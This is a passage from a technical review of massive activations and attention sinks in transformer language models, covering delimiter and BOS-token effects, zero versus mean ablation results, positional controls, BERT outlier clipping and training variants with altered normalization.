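Making a token's vector longer can increase the token's attention to itself. The vector enters the token's score with itself twice, as query and as key, so lengthening it by a factor $c$ multiplies that score by $c^2$, but multiplies the token's scores with earlier tokens only by $c$. Suppose a full stop has a score of 3 with itself and 2 with each of 20 earlier tokens. It gives itself 12% of its attention. If its vector is 1.67 times as long, the scores become 8.33 and 3.33, and its share rises to 88%.

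This works only if the token's attention score with itself is already positive. In a head where that score is negative, the extra length would reduce the token's attention to itself. The early heads must therefore also have learned to match a delimiter's query with its own key, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues do not show.

### Which delimiters become extreme

The example also suggests why extreme values might appear mostly on early delimiters. With 2,000 predecessors instead of 20, the lengthened full stop would give itself only 7% of its attention. This fits Mixtral, where Sun and colleagues found the affected tokens mostly in the early part of 4,096-token texts.

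LLaMA2-7B is harder to explain because only the first full stop or newline develops extreme activations. A second full stop a few tokens later has the same embedding, passes through the same gains and has the same value vector in the first layer. If it divides its attention between itself and the first full stop, its output is no more mixed than if it attended only to itself. Under the self-attention account, both full stops should therefore have extreme activations.

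Sun and colleagues think these tokens store constants. If the model needs only one such token besides the first, it would gain nothing from using a second full stop as well. But the feed-forward block processes each token separately, so attention would first have to carry information about the earlier full stop to the second one. Neither study tests whether it does.

Context also matters for other tokens. In LLaMA2-70B, the numerals "0" and "2" have massive activations in some texts but not in others. A token's embedding is the same in every text, so its alignment with the gains cannot alone determine whether the token has a massive activation.

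Sun and colleagues repeated their test on three models with a BOS token added. The massive activations stayed at the same positions in the sequence in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, but some of them shifted to the BOS token in Mixtral. Sun and colleagues do not explain the shift. One conjecture is that if a Mixtral delimiter develops massive activations by attending to itself, a BOS token that attracts its early attention could prevent this.

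### [SEP] and heads that need to do nothing

The self-attention account concerns how a delimiter acquires its extreme values, while older work examined why other tokens attend to delimiters. In *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort linked BERT's outliers at the separator [SEP] to attention heads that need to leave the residual stream unchanged. Such a head gives almost all its attention to [SEP] and has learned a value vector close to zero for that token, so the head adds almost nothing to the stream.

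The softmax makes it difficult for an attention head to do nothing. In a text of 128 tokens, [SEP] receives 99% of a head's attention only if its score exceeds the others by $\ln(99 \times 127) \approx 9.4$. BERT-base divides its scores by 8, so the raw dot product must be about 76 higher, or 94 higher for 99.9%. Bondarenko and colleagues argue that training produces this gap by enlarging the feed-forward output at [SEP] in an earlier layer. LayerNorm then shrinks large entries in that output, so they must be very large beforehand. Because the softmax never gives the other tokens a weight of exactly zero, training keeps pushing the outlier to grow.

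This explanation ties the outlier to a token's identity. But [SEP] is also among the most frequent tokens in BERT's training text, and Puccetti and colleagues favour frequency as the explanation instead.

Later researchers tested the same idea in decoders by giving each head a gate that can shut off its output. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, a gate controlled by the current hidden state reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 186. A gate controlled only by the token's embedding reduced it only to 1,966, and one controlled only by position reduced it to 1,755. Whether a head needs to suppress its output therefore seems to depend on context, even if it always does so by attending to the same token.

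### Removing the BOS token

The vocabulary probe showed that nearly any token develops extreme activations at position 0 in LLaMA and Qwen models, so these models don't need a BOS token to mark that position. Peng and colleagues tested whether a BOS token still has an effect by measuring the sink rate at position 0 in four models, on 1,024 texts of up to 64 tokens, with and without a BOS token in front.

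They averaged the rate over all layers, then again without the first one, two or three. The table's rates for the first two layers are calculated from the differences between these averages and rounded. All figures are percentages.

| Model | BOS token | All layers | First layer | Second layer | Third layer onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | Yes | 93.69 | 37 | 99 | 95.39 |
| | No | 89.40 | 0 | 0 | 95.35 |
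| LLaMA3.2-1B | Yes | 90.32 | 64 | 100 | 91.53 |
| | No | 79.49 | 0 | 0 | 90.85 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Yes | 96.14 | 78 | 100 | 96.71 |
| | No | 89.78 | 0 | 0 | 96.69 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Yes | 87.45 | 62 | 99 | 87.91 |
| | No | 1.87 | 0 | 2 | 1.92 |

In the LLaMA models, removing the BOS token eliminates the sink in the first two layers but barely changes it in the others, so LLaMA3.1-8B's overall sink rate drops only from 93.69% to 89.40%.

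The first-layer sinks cannot depend on massive activations, because no feed-forward block has processed the token yet. They also cannot depend on the mask that lets the first token attend only to itself, because the mask affects the token's vector only after the first attention block. The heads must be responding to the BOS embedding itself. An ordinary word in first position lacks this embedding and attracts the same attention only after two layers of processing. In LLaMA, the sink therefore depends on the token's identity in the first two layers, while position is enough from the third layer onwards.

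In Mistral-7B-v0.3, by contrast, hardly any head in any layer has a sink at position 0 without the BOS token, so the sink depends on the token's identity throughout the model.

### Does a sliding window explain Mistral?

Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to sliding-window attention, which lets each token attend only to a fixed number of preceding tokens, so later tokens in a long text cannot attend to the first one. They argue that a model trained this way never develops a sink based on position and depends on the BOS embedding instead.

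The explanation requires that the tested release was trained with such a window, which is doubtful. *Mistral 7B* (2023), Mistral AI's announcement of the first release, describes a model with sliding-window attention. But Mistral AI's model card *mistralai-Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0-2* lists "No Sliding-Window Attention" among the changes in version 0.2. Peng and colleagues tested version 0.3, which probably kept that change. The card is somewhat inconsistent, because it also describes the 0.2 instruction model as based on version 0.1, which has a sliding window. Version 0.3 could therefore have inherited weights from a model that had one.

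Results for the first release suggest the opposite. Version 0.1 had a sink rate of 75% at position 0 in the random-token test by Gu and colleagues, which apparently used no BOS token. Sun and colleagues also found massive activations at the first token of Mistral-7B without a BOS token. They cite the 2023 model, so they too probably used the first release. If so, the first release could mark an ordinary first word despite its sliding window, while a later release that probably lacks the window cannot.

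Gu and colleagues also trained small models with sliding windows of different sizes. The sink formed at the first token of the whole text, for all tokens whose window still included it, and not at the first token within each window. Only small windows prevented the sink from forming.

The argument also doesn't explain why Mistral has a sink on the BOS token in 87% of its heads. A BOS token leaves the attention window just as early as any other first token, so if leaving early made position 0 a poor place for a sink, it should have discouraged a sink on the BOS token too.

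How Mistral AI divided its training text may matter more. Developers often join documents together and cut them into chunks of equal length, so a chunk can begin with any word. A model trained on such chunks must handle ordinary words at position 0, unlike a model that always receives a BOS token there. This explanation is untested, and Peng and colleagues say that the BOS token was always visible as the first token during LLaMA's training. If so, LLaMA learned to mark position 0 even though it didn't need to.

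### Repeating the first token

Peng and colleagues also tested whether the BOS embedding or the positional signal makes the better sink. They placed up to eight copies of the BOS token at the start of each text, or omitted BOS and repeated the first ordinary token instead, and measured the prediction loss on the rest of the text. The table shows how much the loss rose between one copy and eight.

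| Model | BOS token repeated | First ordinary token repeated |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

(The paper prints 0.21 for the ordinary token in LLaMA3.1-8B, but the losses in the same row, 2.79 and 2.90, differ by 0.11.)

Repeating the BOS token did more harm in every model. Peng and colleagues conclude that the state LLaMA builds from position alone is more stable and carries less meaning than one based on the BOS embedding.

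A simpler explanation is that the copies together draw attention away from the text. Identical tokens at the start of a text have identical hidden states, so if one copy is a sink, all eight are. If a head gives 80% of its attention to a single sink and 20% to the text, eight equally attractive copies raise the ratio from 4:1 to 32:1, leaving the text only 3%. In LLaMA, copies of an ordinary token act as sinks only from the third layer onwards, while copies of the BOS token also do so in the first two. The extra damage could come from those two layers, regardless of what the tokens mean. Another possible cause is that the models have probably seen far fewer runs of BOS tokens than runs of an ordinary word.

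Mistral's small rise of 0.05 fits this explanation, since an ordinary first token is not a sink in that model and eight copies of it take little attention away from the text. Leaving out the BOS token lowered Mistral's loss from 2.44 to 2.39 but raised LLaMA3.1-8B's from 2.66 to 2.79. Mistral evidently doesn't need a sink at position 0 to predict short texts well. It may still use sinks elsewhere. The measure covers only position 0, and Sun and colleagues found massive activations at delimiters and some common words in Mistral-7B.

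### A fixed token at a chosen position

A BOS token is the same token in every text, and it sits at position 0. To separate the effects of identity and position, Gu and colleagues trained small models on texts that all had the same token at position 0, 1 or 2. The fixed token's sink rate was 74% at position 0, compared with 18% for the first token in an ordinary model. Its rate was 69% at position 1 and 70% at position 2, and in both cases the first token's rate fell to zero.

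These figures describe attention, but Gu and colleagues found a related effect in the hidden states: when they put a trained sink token in front of every text, that token developed massive activations.

However, a sink can also move to a token that differs from text to text. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, the sink rate was 14% at position 1 and only 2% at position 0. Because the token at position 1 varied, the model could have recognized it only by its position.

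*Attention Needs to Focus* doesn't explain why, in its version of the fixed-token experiment, the fixed token took over as the sink only when it was within about 16 tokens of the start. The causal mask may be the reason. The $k$ tokens before position $k$ can't attend to a token there. When the fixed token is at position 2, only two tokens need another sink. At position 16, sixteen do, and the first token is the only one that all of them can attend to. Once the model has learned to make the first token a sink for them, every later token can use it too, so a second sink at the fixed token would add little, even though that token is easy to recognize.

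In Transformer-XL, sinks fall on punctuation and other special tokens. *Attention Needs to Focus* attributes this to training in consecutive blocks. Each block can attend to stored states from the previous one, so the first token of a block usually has predecessors and may lose the advantage of being isolated. Punctuation still occurs in nearly every block and is recognizable by its embedding. The explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it by training the same model without the stored states.

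### Identity, position or both

The evidence divides the models as follows. Some of it concerns massive activations and some only attention.

| Model | What marks the extreme or sink token | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Position | Removing the token embedding at position 0 leaves the sink intact |
| LLaMA2-13B, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 | Position | Nearly every vocabulary item becomes extreme at position 0 |
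| LLaMA3.1, LLaMA3.2 | BOS identity in the first two layers, position afterwards | Sink rates with and without a BOS token |
| LLaMA2-7B | Position, and identity at the first full stop or newline | Location of massive activations |
| LLaMA2-70B, Mixtral, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 | Position, and identity at delimiters and some words | Location of massive activations |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | BOS identity | Sink nearly vanishes without a BOS token |
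| Transformer-XL | Identity of punctuation and special tokens | Attention patterns |

The entries for delimiters are the least certain. In LLaMA2-7B, a full stop can have extreme activations because of its token identity, but whether it does depends on its order among the delimiters. To test the self-attention account for full stops, researchers could block a full stop from attending to itself in the first two layers and see whether its extreme values disappear.

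## What removing the extreme values from a trained model shows

Because the size and location of a massive activation do not show whether the model uses it, researchers overwrite the value while the model runs and compare the predictions with those of the unaltered model. Most set it to zero (zero ablation) or to its average over many texts (mean ablation). In LLaMA2, zero ablation ruins the model's predictions, while mean ablation has almost no effect.

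### Zero against the mean

Sun and colleagues overwrote all massive activations once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the later layers run as usual. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles (WikiText), web pages (C4) and books (PG-19), and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

| Model | Massive activations | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
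| LLaMA2-7B | Unaltered | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| | Set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| | Set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unaltered | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| | Set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Three of the five tests have two answer choices and the other two usually have four, so guessing would score about 40% on average. After zero ablation, both models score no higher than that.

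To see why the contrast matters, split the value $a$ that a massive activation takes in a particular text into its average and a deviation:

$$a = \bar a + \delta$$

Zero ablation removes both $\bar a$ and $\delta$, while mean ablation removes only $\delta$. The average $\bar a$ is the same for every text, so it gives later layers no information about the text they are processing. Any such information must be in $\delta$, and removing $\delta$ raised perplexity by 0.02 at most. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as fixed biases, like the constant $b$ in a linear layer $Wx + b$.

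The extreme values vary a little between texts. Over 100 texts, the two largest in LLaMA2-7B were 2,556.8 ± 141.0 and −1,507.0 ± 83.0, and those in LLaMA2-13B were −1,277.5 ± 14.6 and −787.8 ± 8.0. A deviation of 141 is hundreds of times larger than an ordinary entry, but normalization probably removes most of it. In LLaMA2-7B, both channels vary by 5.5% of their average and their ratio is almost fixed, so they probably rise and fall together. Dividing by the root mean square removes such a common factor before the vector enters the next block, so later blocks could make little use of the variation even if it reflected the text.

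Perplexity also barely changes when the model's prediction at the first token gets worse. In a text of 4,096 tokens, raising the loss at one position by 4 raises the average loss by 0.001, which would move a perplexity of 5.47 to about 5.475. Mean ablation could therefore ruin the model's prediction of the second token without visibly changing the perplexity in the table.

### How one token affects the rest

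In LLaMA2-13B, zero ablation changes two numbers at the first token and nothing else, yet the model fails on the whole text. The damage can reach later tokens only through attention. Sun and colleagues examined this route by splitting the attention output at token $k$ into two sums:

$$o_k = \sum_{i \in C} a_{ki}\,v_i + \sum_{i \notin C} a_{ki}\,v_i$$

$C$ is the set of tokens with massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, the first sum was nearly identical for all later tokens in a text. It also looked much the same across four other inputs in layers 3, 15 and 30. Attention to these tokens thus adds roughly the same vector everywhere, although the evidence is plots rather than a measured similarity.

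Zero ablation removes this constant vector, but it also enlarges the rest of the first token's normalized vector. In the earlier example from LLaMA2-7B, the other 4,094 entries are about 240 times larger after normalization once the two extreme values are gone. The first token then has an ordinary key and an ordinary value vector, a state that later layers did not encounter in training. Those layers might fail because they lack the constant, because the attention sink is gone, or because the first token's usually suppressed content now spreads to other tokens. Zeroing the two entries after normalization instead would keep the rest of the vector suppressed and so rule out the last possibility.

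The same contrast appears in CLIP ViT-L, an image model without a causal mask, whose massive activations fall on different patches in different images. Zeroing the two largest lowered its accuracy considerably, but setting them to their means barely changed it. A network can therefore depend on an extreme constant value without keeping it at a fixed position.

Sun and colleagues also tested DINOv2-reg, a family of image models with four additional trained tokens called registers. In the largest model, the massive activations occur only on the third register. The researchers replaced the complete state of every register, after every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. This changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points in any of the four model sizes, so in these models even a register's whole vector can be the same for every image.

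These tests show what a trained model's weights depend on, not whether the model needed extreme values to learn. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model trained with a gate on its value vectors kept a partial sink with much smaller activations.

### Models that hardly notice

Owen and colleagues repeated the ablations on eighteen models, with and without a BOS token. The table gives WikiText perplexities for half of them.

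| Model | With BOS, unaltered | With BOS, set to zero | Without BOS, unaltered | Without BOS, set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.22 | 30.21 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.97 | 10.98 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.06 | 6.18 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 14.35 | 15.87 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 122.60 | no massive activations |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.88 | 117.27 |
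| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.12 | 8,115 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million | 5.00 | 1.8 million |
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 310 million | no massive activations |

Models vary widely in how much zero ablation harms them, and LLaMA2 is at one extreme. Zero ablation also severely damaged the performance of two LLaMA3.2 models and OLMo-7B, but it barely affected GPT-2, OPT-6.7B, Phi-2, Phi-4 or Gemma-3-12B. A model that guessed evenly among 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000. The ablated Mistral's perplexity is far higher, so it must be concentrating probability on wrong tokens.

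Mean ablation had much more uniform effects across models. With a BOS token, it hardly changed perplexity in any model. Without one, it raised the perplexity of Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B by up to 7%, so a constant cannot fully replace the values in these two models.

Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would fail, only a weak pattern in which damage tended to be worse when the values rose abruptly in the first layers, stayed level and fell abruptly at the end. LLaMA2-7B fits this pattern, and so does Falcon-2-11B, whose values climb in several steps and whose perplexity rose only from 4.91 to 5.28. Gemma-7B is an exception, because its largest values come in the last layer, yet it had the worst damage.

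The ablation method may explain this pattern. Like Sun and colleagues, Owen and colleagues zeroed the values only once, where they first appear. In Phi-2 and OPT the values build up over many layers, so later blocks may have restored them. Owen and colleagues don't report how large the values were afterwards. This explanation fits GPT-2 less well, because a single early block supplies most of the value in channel 447.

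Suppressing the channels in every layer would prevent such a recovery. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) fixes three channels at zero or at their median before and after every layer of GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA3-8B. It concludes that the causal link between massive activations and attention sinks depends on the architecture. The timing also differs, with the extreme values appearing two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and together with it in LLaMA3-8B. The paper warns that fixing the whole stream is a stronger intervention than the one Sun and colleagues made, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

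### A channel is not the same thing at every token

Setting a channel to zero or another fixed value at all tokens can in effect test only a single token. Suppose a channel holds 2,000 at the first token and 0.2 at each of 1,023 others. Zeroing it everywhere changes the first token by 2,000 and each of the rest by 0.2, so the first token accounts for 99.999% of the total squared change. If predictions then get worse throughout the text, the damage may have started at the first token and reached the others through attention, as it must in LLaMA2-13B, so the result doesn't show that every token needs the channel. The same operation on a persistent outlier such as BERT's channel 557 directly changes nearly every token by a large amount.

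Averages over tokens hide the difference. If the channel holds $M$ at the first of $T$ tokens and $m$ at all others, its mean magnitude is

$$\frac{M + (T-1)\,m}{T} \approx \frac{M}{T} + m$$

The first term shrinks as the text grows, although nothing in the model has changed. With $M = 2{,}000$ and $m = 0.2$:

| Tokens in text | Mean | Root mean square | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 125.2 | 500 | 0.2 |
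| 64 | 31.4 | 250 | 0.2 |
| 1,024 | 2.15 | 62.5 | 0.2 |
| 4,096 | 0.69 | 31.3 | 0.2 |

A second channel that holds 5 at every token has a mean of 5 at any text length. It ranks below the first channel by mean magnitude in a text of 64 tokens, but above it in a text of 1,024. Researchers who study the same model with different text lengths could therefore choose different channels to ablate. Ranking by the median instead would not detect an extreme value that occurs only at the first token.

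The choice of average matters even more for mean ablation. Replacing the channel's value at every token with its mean over all 1,024 tokens, 2.15, removes 99.9% of the extreme value and gives every other token more than ten times its usual value. For the token with the extreme value, this is almost the same as zero ablation, and in LLaMA2 it would presumably cause the same collapse. Owen and colleagues avoided the problem by computing separate means for position 0 and for later tokens. Fixing a channel at its median over tokens also removes the massive activation instead of preserving its constant part, because it gives the first token an ordinary value.

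### Controls for position

The simplest precaution is to report the first token separately, along with any delimiter that has extreme values. This applies to every statistic that combines tokens, including a channel's mean. In the LLaMA2-7B example, the first token would account for about 98% of the total squared length of 1,024 token vectors, so a measure built on squared lengths would mostly describe that one token. The same precaution applies to the loss, because perplexity is insensitive to a change at a single position.

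The next step is to ablate by position. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) leaves out the feed-forward output at the BOS token alone, in the layers where massive activations emerge:

$$x_{\text{BOS}}^{(\ell+1)} \leftarrow x_{\text{BOS}}^{(\ell)} + \text{Attn}^{(\ell)}(x_{\text{BOS}})$$

The edit removes the first token's feed-forward output in these layers and leaves every other token's output intact. With this change, the sink rate stayed at zero in every layer. The effect that the paper calls compression, a sharp drop in the variety of token vectors in the middle layers, also failed to appear. One token was therefore responsible for what looked like a property of the entire text. But because the edit removes the block's output in all channels, it shows which token is responsible more precisely than which channel. The complementary test would zero the extreme channels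 at every token except the first. If this did no harm, it would confirm that the model doesn't need the ordinary values in those channels.

Replacing the value at the chosen position with zero, and separately with its mean, shows whether a constant is enough. Zeroing removes both the constant and any information the value carries, so damage from it doesn't show which one the model needed. If using the mean does no harm, the model may need only the constant, or no later layer may use it at all. GPT-2 and OPT-6.7B may be examples of an unused constant, since neither replacement affects their perplexity much.

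Zeroing random channels is an informative comparison only if their values are similar in size to the extreme ones. Sun and colleagues zeroed an equal number of activations close to the median and found no loss of performance. But this changes each activation by only about 0.2, while zeroing the largest massive activation changes it by more than 2,500, so the result shows only that the model tolerates tiny changes. Ran-Milo and colleagues' comparison, which zeroed random key columns in GPT-2, has a similar weakness, because a column contributes in proportion to the value in its channel.

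A matched control for removing the extreme value is hard to find, because no other channel at the first token holds a comparable value. Researchers could create one by moving the extreme value into a random channel. The vector's length would stay the same, so normalization would shrink the other entries just as much, and any damage would have to come from the weights that read specific channels. In the search for super weights, researchers came closer to a matched comparison, because some of the other weights they removed were larger.

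Each ablation test needs inputs with and without a BOS token, because the token can change where the extreme values are. *House of Cards* (2024) describes an example in which adding a BOS token moved the massive activations from the first delimiter to the BOS token. It also found that some first words in Mistral-7B did not trigger massive activations. If a text starts with such a word, ablating position 0 would remove no extreme values, even if the model depended heavily on those at later positions.

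Mistral-7B-v0.3 seems to depend on extreme values, but not at the first position. Without a BOS token it has almost no sink at position 0, yet zeroing its massive activations still raises its perplexity from 5 to 1.8 million. The values it depends on are therefore probably at delimiters or common words.

Leaving out the BOS token does not reliably isolate the effect of removing massive activations, however. In Gemma-2-9B, it removes them and raises perplexity from 6.38 to 122.60, while zeroing them with the token in place raises perplexity only to 7.09. Either the model uses the BOS token for something besides carrying extreme values, or later layers rebuild the values after they are zeroed.

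### Clipping vectors that BERT has finished computing

Luo and colleagues also set outlier channels to zero, but they reported a benefit. They ran BERT and RoBERTa unaltered and copied the token vectors from each layer. They then set the outlier channels in the copies to zero, which they call clipping, and used the clipped vectors to compare words and sentences.

They first measured the cosine similarity between randomly chosen words from 1,000 pairs of sentences. Before clipping, the average in RoBERTa was above 0.5 in every layer after the first non-input layer. After clipping, random pairs in both models had a similarity near zero, so the vectors no longer shared a common direction and were close to isotropic.

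A single outlier that is nearly the same for every word can produce most of this effect. Suppose two vectors of 768 channels both have −10 in one channel and unrelated values with a magnitude of about 0.5 in the others. The outlier contributes 100 to their dot product, and each squared length is about 292, so their cosine is about 0.34. Setting that channel to zero in both vectors lowers the cosine to about 0.

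Clipping also slightly improved results on the word-in-context test, in which a program decides whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Luo and colleagues answered "yes" if the cosine between the word's two vectors exceeded a threshold.

| Test | BERT | BERT, clipped | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sense, accuracy | 67.5% | 68.4% | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B), correlation × 100 | 58.61 | 63.06 | 56.60 | 60.61 |
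| Film reviews (SST-2), accuracy | 85.9% | 85.4% | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Film reviews (IMDB), accuracy | 86.8% | 86.4% | 91.5% | 91.6% |
| Film reviews in five grades (SST-5), accuracy | 46.2% | 46.1% | 46.9% | 47.0% |

The gain of 0.9 points on word sense is about 49 of 5,428 sentence pairs. It may be partly due to the procedure, because Luo and colleagues tried only nine thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9, and chose the best layer and threshold on the same pairs. Before clipping, the outlier pushes all cosines into a narrow range near the top of the scale, where steps of 0.1 are coarse. RoBERTa's best threshold was 0.9, the highest they tried, so a higher one might have worked better without any clipping.

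The improvement on sentence similarity is more convincing. It appeared in both models on all seven datasets, although it ranged from 0.14 to 5.85 points. On the three supervised tasks, where Luo and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the vectors, clipping made a difference of at most half a point. Unlike cosine similarity, a trained classifier can learn to discount an uninformative channel.

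These results don't conflict with the collapse of LLaMA2. Both operations set values to zero, but clipping does so after the model has finished with the vector, so no later layer uses the altered version. Clipping also removes a persistent outlier from nearly every token, rather than an extreme value from one. A channel can interfere with comparisons between vectors and still be essential to the network that produced them, as Kovaleva and colleagues' tests on a running BERT showed.

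### Small changes to channel 447

All these replacements are drastic, and a model's reaction to them may reveal little about how it normally works. The 2025 online study that followed channel 447 through GPT-2 small made a much smaller change. It raised or lowered the channel's value at the first position, which is about 30 directly after normalization, by 0.1 at that point and recorded how attention to the position changed.

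From layer 4 to layer 11, raising the value increased attention to the first token in 99.9% of combinations of head and later position. Lowering it had the opposite effect. The same tendency appeared in Gemma-2-2B and a LLaMA3.2 model.

Making the change after normalization leaves the denominator and the first token's other channels unaffected, so the result isolates the channel's direct influence on the first token's key. But the 99.9% count concerns only the direction of the resulting change, and its size may be small. With the invented weight of 1.2 from the earlier GPT-2 example, a step of 0.1 raises the score by 0.015 after the division by 8. If the first token had 65% of the attention, it would gain about a third of a percentage point. The test also used a single short prompt.

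Together with the results of Owen and colleagues, this makes GPT-2 a useful case. Channel 447 draws attention to the first token in almost every head, yet zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity only from 30.42 to 30.57. Unless later layers restored the zeroed activations, GPT-2 can lose a good part of this mechanism and still predict text about as well as before.

### Extreme values and robustness

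A different proposal is that extreme values protect a network's predictions from small disturbances. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, start from the points at which neurons switch on or off. For a neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ that outputs zero for negative inputs, these points form a plane, and the distance of a vector $x$ from it is

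$$\text{dist}(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|}$$

A large entry in $x$ can increase this distance for many neurons at once. Suppose a neuron weights 200 input channels equally and has no bias, and the entries of $x$ have magnitude about 1 and random signs. The typical distance is then about 1. Raising one entry to 100 puts $x$ about 7 from the plane, and no disturbance shorter than that can switch the neuron.

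Fahradyan and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large entry keeps a vector at any desired distance from all such planes. The proof requires that the entry dominates the vector and that every neuron gives that entry's channel enough weight. It also leaves out attention and normalization. Leaving out normalization matters because normalization caps the size of any entry. Normalization could still provide some protection, because dividing by a large root mean square shrinks disturbances in the other channels.

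In a test on three trained models, researchers zeroed either the four or six largest activations or the same number of random ones. They then measured consistency and local complexity. Consistency is the share of predictions that stay the same after small changes to the input chosen to mislead the model. Local complexity is the number of neurons that switch on or off within a small neighbourhood of the input.

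| Model | Activations zeroed | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | None | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| | 4 largest | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| | 4 random | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| Small GPT trained on Shakespeare | None | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| | 4 largest | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| | 4 random | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
| Pythia-160M | None | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483 |
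| | 6 largest | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,256 |
| | 6 random | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,518 |

Removing the largest activations made every model easier to disturb, and the number of nearby switching points rose as predicted. But the random activations used for comparison were not matched for size, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one by Sun and colleagues. Accuracy also fell steeply, by more than half in the small GPT. Damage of any kind may make a model's predictions less clear-cut and therefore easier for an attacker to overturn.

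Fahradyan and colleagues do not report a mean ablation, which would help test whether a constant offset is enough to keep vectors away from the switching points. If it is, setting the values to their means should preserve robustness. In one of their networks, a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the large activations appear in different channels for different digits, so they carry information about the input and can't be fixed biases.

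Fahradyan and colleagues found large activations at every token in the small GPT and in Pythia. They tracked the average over all tokens, which mixes any special value at the first token with the rest. They argue that the pattern makes sense because a language model makes a prediction at every token, while the vision transformer classifies an image from its [CLS] token alone and has its large values there. By the same reasoning, an extreme value that occurs only at the first token would not directly protect the predictions at later ones. They note that LLaMA2 does not have large values at every token and leave open whether such models become robust in the same way.

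## What changes when models are trained differently

Researchers have trained models from scratch with one part of the design or training procedure changed, to find out whether a model could learn equally well without extreme values. Their results bear on three explanations of why the values exist.

One explanation is that the large activations have a function. They may support sinks that let heads do nothing, as Bondarenko and colleagues proposed for [SEP]. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* summarizes Barbero and colleagues (2025) as arguing that sinks keep token vectors from mixing too much in deep models. A toy model shows how this could work. Suppose each token's vector has a shared part and an individual part, and each layer adds the average of all vectors to every token. The individual parts cancel in the average, so each layer doubles the shared part and leaves the individual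 parts unchanged. After ten layers, the shared part is 1,024 times as large. If every token instead gives 90% of its attention to a sink whose value vector is zero, each layer adds only a tenth of the average, and the shared part grows 2.6-fold over ten layers. Peng and colleagues add that a stable first-token state gives attention heads a consistent target during training.

In the other two explanations, the values are a by-product. Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute them to the pre-norm design, and Kaul and colleagues attribute them to the softmax and the Adam optimizer.

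If the largest activations serve a function, a model should stop producing them when it has another way to perform that function. If they are a by-product, changing the normalization or the optimizer should remove them without making the model worse, even if the model is given no substitute.

### Changing the normalization

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained about forty versions of a LLaMA-type model with seven billion parameters, usually changing one setting at a time. The table lists the versions that best separate extreme values from sinks.

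| Version | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Block outputs normalized as well | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Block outputs normalized; inputs normalized only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh in place of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each channel of the attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
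| Training loss only on positions 1,024–4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The sink rate here counts a head if any token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30% of the attention on average. The largest value can also occur at any token. The table therefore shows how strong the two effects are, but not whether they occur at position 0.

Normalizing each block's output reduced the largest activation by 86% and left the sink rate almost unchanged. A baseline block can add values in the thousands in one step, but the extra RMSNorm limits how much a single block can add. With 4,096 channels, no entry of the normalized output can exceed 64 before the gain, so a value of 520 requires either a large gain or contributions from at least nine blocks.

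DynamicTanh works differently. It transforms each channel separately, without dividing by the length of the whole vector:

$$\text{DynamicTanh}(x)_i = g_i \tanh(\alpha x_i) + b_i$$

Under RMSNorm, a huge entry suppresses all the others, which makes the first token's normalized vector nearly constant. With DynamicTanh, an extreme value doesn't have this effect, because the tanh function levels off at −1 and 1. A huge entry comes out hardly larger than a moderately large one, and the other channels keep their values. The largest value in this model was only 153, but the sink rate rose to 61%. Sun, Canziani and colleagues inspected the attention patterns and found that the model still used the first token as its sink.

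Both results suggest that a model can form sinks without values in the thousands. They also support the pre-norm explanation for the size of the values, since changing the normalization made them much smaller without raising perplexity. However, a value of 520 could still be a massive activation by the 2024 criterion, which also depends on the median, and the table gives no medians. The modified models may also use smaller outliers for the same purpose as the large ones.

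### Larger values with fewer sinks

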